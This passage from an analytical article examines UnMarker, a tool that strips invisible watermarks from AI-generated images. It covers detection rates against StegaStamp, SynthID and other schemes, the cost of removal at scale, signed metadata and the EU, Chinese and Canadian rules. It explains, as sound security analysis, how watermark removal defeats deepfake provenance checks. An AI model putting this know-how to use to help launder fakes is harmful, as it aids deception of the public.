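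The calculation fails if the decoder's errors aren't random. A bias toward certain bits, like the one Fernandez and colleagues had to correct, would recur in every picture and add up along with the signal.

A company could also retrain its detector on attacked images. Kassis and Hengartner didn't test this, because making enough training examples at several minutes each would have taken too long. They argue that it would fail for the same reason as purification. This doesn't follow, because retraining, unlike purification, changes the detector and could teach it to recognize weaker traces.

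In the closest test, Song and colleagues retrained Stable Signature's detector on 500 images altered by DeMark, and its detection rate rose only from 25% to 32%.

### Is a watermark useless below 50%?

Kassis and Hengartner consider a scheme defeated when its detector flags fewer than half of the watermarked images. They reason that nobody checks most pictures, so a detector matters only when a picture is controversial. Without other information, they treat such a picture as equally likely to be fake or real. Someone who judged such pictures by tossing a coin would catch half of the fakes, so they conclude that a scheme that catches fewer isn't worth using. They acknowledge that a detector does better than a coin on real pictures, but consider this irrelevant to security, which in their view depends only on catching fakes.

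All seven schemes failed by this standard, but StegaStamp's failure is uncertain. Its measured rate of 43% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because the test used only 100 images, so the true rate could be slightly above 50%.

The larger problem is that the standard ignores false alarms. Flipping a coin would identify half of the fakes, but it would also label half of the real pictures as fake. A useless program that labeled every picture as fake would pass the test perfectly.

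StegaStamp shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of the suspicious pictures are real and the other half are fakes that had StegaStamp watermarks until someone ran UnMarker on them. The detector flags 43% of the fakes and, at the threshold of 63 bits, about 0.6% of the real pictures. The probabilities are then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.43}{0.43 + 0.006} \approx 98.6\%$$

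$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{0.57}{0.57 + 0.994} \approx 36\%$$

A coin toss would leave both probabilities at 50%. A positive result from the detector is still strong evidence that a picture is fake, and a negative result makes a fake somewhat less likely, but the detector no longer catches most fakes.

The first figure also depends on the even odds. If only one suspicious picture in 100 were fake, a flagged picture would have about a 42% chance of being fake, because false alarms on the many real pictures would outnumber the correct detections. A company would then need a stricter threshold, which UnMarker would beat more often. Keeping false alarms below one in a million, for instance, would require 74 matching bits out of 100, far above the average of 61 left after the attack.

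The 50% standard makes more sense for an attacker who needs just one picture to get through. That attacker has a 57% chance of success against StegaStamp, but can't check in advance whether a particular picture will pass. For someone who posts ten attacked pictures, the chance that all of them escape detection is about 0.4% (0.57 to the tenth power), if the detector's results are independent.

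## Watermarks as evidence of origin after UnMarker

The University of Waterloo publicized UnMarker in July 2025, more than a year after the paper first appeared, with a press release titled *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. It claimed that UnMarker can remove any watermark from an AI-generated image, even if the attacker doesn't know whether the image has one. The published tests covered seven schemes, so the claim about any watermark depends on the argument about what all watermarks have in common. UnMarker changes the image's spectrum as much as its limit on visible change allows, without looking for the watermark, although the release describes it as looking for unusual frequencies and distorting them.

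In the UnMarker paper, Kassis and Hengartner call watermarking "not a viable defense against deepfakes" and urge researchers to explore alternatives. Kassis complained in a Canadian Press story, paNOW's *Canadian researchers create tool to remove anti-deepfake watermarks from AI content* (2025), that academia and industry had "basically abandoned all other approaches."

### Could a stronger watermark survive?

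Kassis and Hengartner expect future watermarks to fail too. They argue that a watermark has to spread through the image's spectrum to survive cropping and compression, and UnMarker can disrupt it there. A company could make the mark stronger, but people would begin to see it. Hiding the mark in particular pixels would limit the scheme to a narrow range of pictures.

Making a watermark stronger also makes it more visible. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) developed SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google puts on all its AI-generated images. They note in *SynthID-Image* that robust watermarking would be trivial if the mark could be visible. StegaStamp, which kept the highest detection rate against UnMarker, may already be near the limit of what stays invisible. Iqbal found that it changed pictures by an LPIPS score of 0.145 for faces and 0.179 for everyday scenes. Kassis and Hengartner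 took 0.15 as the point where changes start to become visible, though they may have used a different version of LPIPS.

Gowal and colleagues treat the amount of information in the mark as a third factor in the trade-off, so a company that needs only a yes-or-no answer might gain some robustness by storing less.

The earlier example of a secret list of pluses and minuses explains the trade-off. Changing each pixel of a 400-by-400 image by one brightness level, as the list directs, added 160,000 to the detector's total, while the picture's own content shifted it by about 20,000. Random noise does little harm because an attacker who doesn't know the list strengthens the mark about as often as they weaken it. Changing every pixel by ten levels at random typically shifts the total by only 4,000. But averaging each pixel with its eight neighbors cuts the mark to a ninth of its strength, about 18,000,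 which is too little for the detector to distinguish reliably from the effect of the picture's content.

The designer can resist smoothing by giving all the pixels in each 20-by-20 patch the same sign. There are only 400 such patches, so the picture's light and dark areas cancel less completely. If a patch's average brightness typically varies by 40 levels, the picture shifts the total by about 320,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, the mark must then change each pixel by almost five brightness levels for the detector to catch it half the time, and patches that strong may be visible in a clear sky.

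A better detector could estimate the picture's contribution and subtract it, which would allow a weaker mark. The attacker still doesn't know the signs, and shifting each patch up or down by five levels at random would move the total by only about 40,000. So a strong enough secret pattern could survive a blind attack if the detector can realign a cropped image. Experiments would have to show whether such a pattern could also stay invisible. UnMarker's success against seven existing schemes suggests that this would be hard, but doesn't rule it out.

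### The impossibility theorem

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without a significant loss of quality. Their theorem covers every such scheme, including those with a secret key and a private detector.

Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof that the attacker has a tool that checks whether an output is a good response to the original prompt, and another that makes small random changes with a reasonable chance of preserving quality, such as repainting a corner of the picture. The attacker makes one change after another and discards any that spoil the picture. They also assume that this random walk soon reaches all parts of the set of good outputs, so that its end point barely depends on its starting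 point.

The theorem then follows from the false positive rate. The walk doesn't depend on the secret key, so once the final picture no longer depends on the starting one, it is no more likely to match the key than an unrelated picture is. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures will flag about 1% of the final pictures.

The theorem is more general than UnMarker, but it guarantees only that the final picture is good, not that it looks like the original. A walk that starts from a white tiger wearing a crown may end at a different tiger. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a watermark that survives every change too small for people to notice. Kassis and Hengartner consider such a watermark unattainable, and they have experiments to support this, but no proof.

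The assumption about the random walk may also be wrong. Good pictures may form separate clusters that small changes can't connect. The walk would then stay near its start and might keep some of the mark. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve, which seems likely because stronger models judge and repaint pictures better.

### The claim about SynthID

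SynthID matters more in practice than any of the seven schemes in the UnMarker paper. Gowal and colleagues reported that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The University of Waterloo listed SynthID among the systems on which UnMarker worked more than half the time, but the UnMarker paper doesn't report a test on SynthID because no company had answered the requests for access.

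According to the United Nations University's article *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*, UnMarker reduced the detection rate of Google's SynthID from 100% to about 21%. The article quotes Kassis telling The Register, a technology news site, that the attack was "extremely effective" against SynthID. It doesn't give the number of images, the false positive rate or the amount of visible change, or explain how SynthID's detector treated doubtful cases. That last omission could matter because the detector can abstain instead of answering yes or no, and a count of positive answers would treat every abstention as a miss.

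The figure is plausible. Like HiDDeN and StegaStamp, SynthID uses one neural network to add a mark to a finished image and another to read it, and UnMarker reduced detection to 0% for HiDDeN and 43% for StegaStamp. But this similarity is no substitute for a documented test, since Google may have trained its networks against a much wider range of damage. Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the test. As of October 2025, Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers, and its own published results are for SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners.

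AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened* reports that in April 2026 Google denied that a tool could reliably remove SynthID. That denial concerned another developer's work and doesn't answer Kassis.

Google doesn't claim that SynthID is unbreakable. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and robustness against deliberate attacks "an extremely challenging problem." The threats they list include removing the mark, forging it on other images, copying the watermarking model and extracting its secrets. Some of their defenses would do nothing against UnMarker. It never queries the detector, so limiting queries doesn't hinder it, and it doesn't need a substitute detector, so making the marks hard to imitate doesn't help either. Resistance to UnMarker depends on how much damage the detector can tolerate.

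### The case for an imperfect watermark

Google says it aims to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. By that standard, a watermark can be useful even if a determined attacker can remove it.

Removing one watermark with UnMarker costs less than $3, which is unlikely to stop someone who wants a single fake. The cost matters more at scale. At five minutes per image, 10,000 images would take 833 hours and about $27,000 at the rental price that Kassis and Hengartner quote. Kassis later gave a maximum of two minutes per image in paNOW, which would reduce the cost to about $11,000. Song and colleagues' later attack takes 0.6 seconds per image, so after training it would need only 100 minutes, or about $55 at the same hourly price. Song and colleagues didn't test it on the two most resistant watermarks, but a defense that depends on removal being expensive becomes weaker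 as attacks get cheaper.

The better argument is that most people won't attack the watermark at all. Suppose that every fake starts with a StegaStamp watermark, that the detector catches all untouched copies and 43% of attacked ones, and that a share *a* of the people posting fakes use UnMarker. The detector then catches

$$1 - 0.57a$$

of the fakes. If one in ten people uses the attack, the detector still catches 94%. If nine in ten do, it catches 49%.

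Much of the disagreement is about which of these cases matters. A platform that wants to label the many ordinary AI images is closer to the first. Kassis and Hengartner had political smears and non-consensual pornography in mind, and people who make those have more reason to remove the watermark. A watermark can therefore have a high average detection rate across all images and still fail on the most harmful ones.

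### Signed metadata and company records

As well as watermarking an image, a company can attach signed metadata, a cryptographically signed statement of the image's origin and editing history. A coalition that includes large technology companies developed C2PA, the best-known standard for this metadata. Forging a valid statement requires the signer's secret key, so the statement is stronger evidence than a watermark while it remains attached. It can also include much more detail.

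Signed metadata is also much easier to lose than a watermark. Gowal and colleagues point out that software often strips metadata by accident and anyone can remove it deliberately. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata. If the metadata stays with an edited file, its signature no longer matches the changed pixels unless the editing program adds a new signed entry. A watermark degrades more gradually. It usually survives a screenshot or mild compression, and it fails when accumulated damage weakens it below the detector's threshold.

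Companies can also keep records of the images they generate and search them for a match. A search for exact copies fails if a single pixel changes, but a search by appearance can still find an image after ordinary editing. It should also work after UnMarker, which is designed to keep the image looking the same. It is more likely to miss an image rebuilt with a general-purpose image model, because the result may look noticeably different. The company must also store information about billions of images, some of them private, and near matches become more common as the collection grows. The records cover only images generated by that company.

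These signals have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense as long as one doesn't depend on another. C2PA allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of the metadata, so that someone can recover it after software has stripped the original. If an attacker also removes the watermark, no one can recover the metadata this way.

No combination can turn missing evidence into proof that a picture is real. The picture may come from an open model whose user switched the watermark off, or from a company whose detector the checker can't use. An attacker may also have removed every signal. The earlier calculation gave a 36% chance that an unflagged picture was fake, starting from even odds, but it assumed that every fake once had a StegaStamp watermark. If half of them never had one, the detector flags only 21.5% of all fakes, and the chance rises to

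$$\frac{0.785}{0.785 + 0.994} \approx 44\%$$

Because UnMarker can remove a watermark, failing to detect one is very little evidence that an image is not AI-generated. Detecting a watermark is more informative, but it is evidence of the image's origin and doesn't show that anyone is being dishonest. An attacker may forge the mark on a real photograph, or the owner may have used a watermarking AI tool for a harmless edit.

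### Two watermarks in one image

In 2026 Iqbal put HiDDeN and StegaStamp watermarks in the same images to test whether two could protect an image better than one. Each of UnMarker's two frequency stages, used alone, left one of the marks largely readable.

Running both stages damaged both marks. The table shows the average share of bits that the detectors read correctly over the 50 images.

| Order of watermarks | Order of attack stages | HiDDeN | StegaStamp |
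|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN, then StegaStamp | high, then low frequency | 57% | 69% |
| HiDDeN, then StegaStamp | low, then high frequency | 61% | 66% |
| StegaStamp, then HiDDeN | high, then low frequency | 62% | 62% |
| StegaStamp, then HiDDeN | low, then high frequency | 61% | 59% |
| No watermark, no attack | none | 58% | 51% |

HiDDeN was nearly unreadable in every case. StegaStamp did better, especially when Iqbal added it second. Its average bit accuracies of 66% and 69% are above the 63% that Kassis and Hengartner required for a 100-bit message, so at that length and threshold a detector might still have flagged many of these images, though Iqbal didn't measure detection rates. Iqbal's attack also left out cropping, and Kassis and Hengartner found a similar 65% for StegaStamp when they ran both frequency stages without it.

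The full UnMarker attack has two stages, one targeting high frequencies and the other low frequencies. An attacker who doesn't know which watermark an image has must run both, so adding HiDDeN to StegaStamp creates no extra work for them and helps only against someone who runs a single stage. Iqbal concludes that two watermarks make removal harder because UnMarker targets either high or low frequencies, not both at once, but this is true only of each stage, not of the full attack.

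A company might gain more by combining two watermarks that each partly survive. UnMarker left StegaStamp detectable in 43% of images and Tree-Ring in 40%. If the same picture could carry both, and if each survived independently of the other, at least one would remain in

$$1 - 0.57 \times 0.60 \approx 66\%$$

of images. Both conditions are uncertain. The two marks use low frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the images on which one survives may tend to be the same images on which the other does. A second detector also adds its own false alarms.

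### What laws and companies require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can recognize them. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic began marking text from its Claude models worldwide from that date to meet the EU's rules. UnMarker works only on images, but the example shows that a European rule can change what a company does everywhere.

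Article 50 of the Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible," with allowance for cost and the state of the art. It doesn't name an attack that a watermark must survive or set a minimum detection rate. A regulator could therefore use UnMarker to show that a mark isn't robust, and a company could use it to argue that nothing much better is feasible. The European Commission's first draft of a code of practice, from December 2025, favored several layers of marking over any single technique.

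Iqbal notes that China has required companies to make AI-altered media identifiable since 2023 and began to require both visible and invisible labels in 2025. Under the 2025 rules, the invisible label must be an entry in the file's metadata, while watermarks are only encouraged. Taking a screenshot is enough to remove the metadata label, so UnMarker isn't the main technical threat to it. The rules also prohibit people from maliciously deleting or altering labels, so the authorities can punish removal even though they can't prevent it.

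Canada's 2023 voluntary code asks developers for a "freely available method" of detecting their systems' output, paNOW reports. It is hard to offer such a method while keeping the detector secret, and attackers could use a public detector to check whether they had removed a watermark. The attacker in UnMarker's tests could not do this, so the results may understate how often attackers would succeed against a public detector.

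Google now relies more on its invisible watermark, SynthID. On 14 August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that users could remove the visible label while SynthID would remain. This changes little for a determined faker, who could easily crop out or paint over a visible label. It matters more for ordinary viewers, who may now see no sign that a picture came from an AI unless someone runs the detector.
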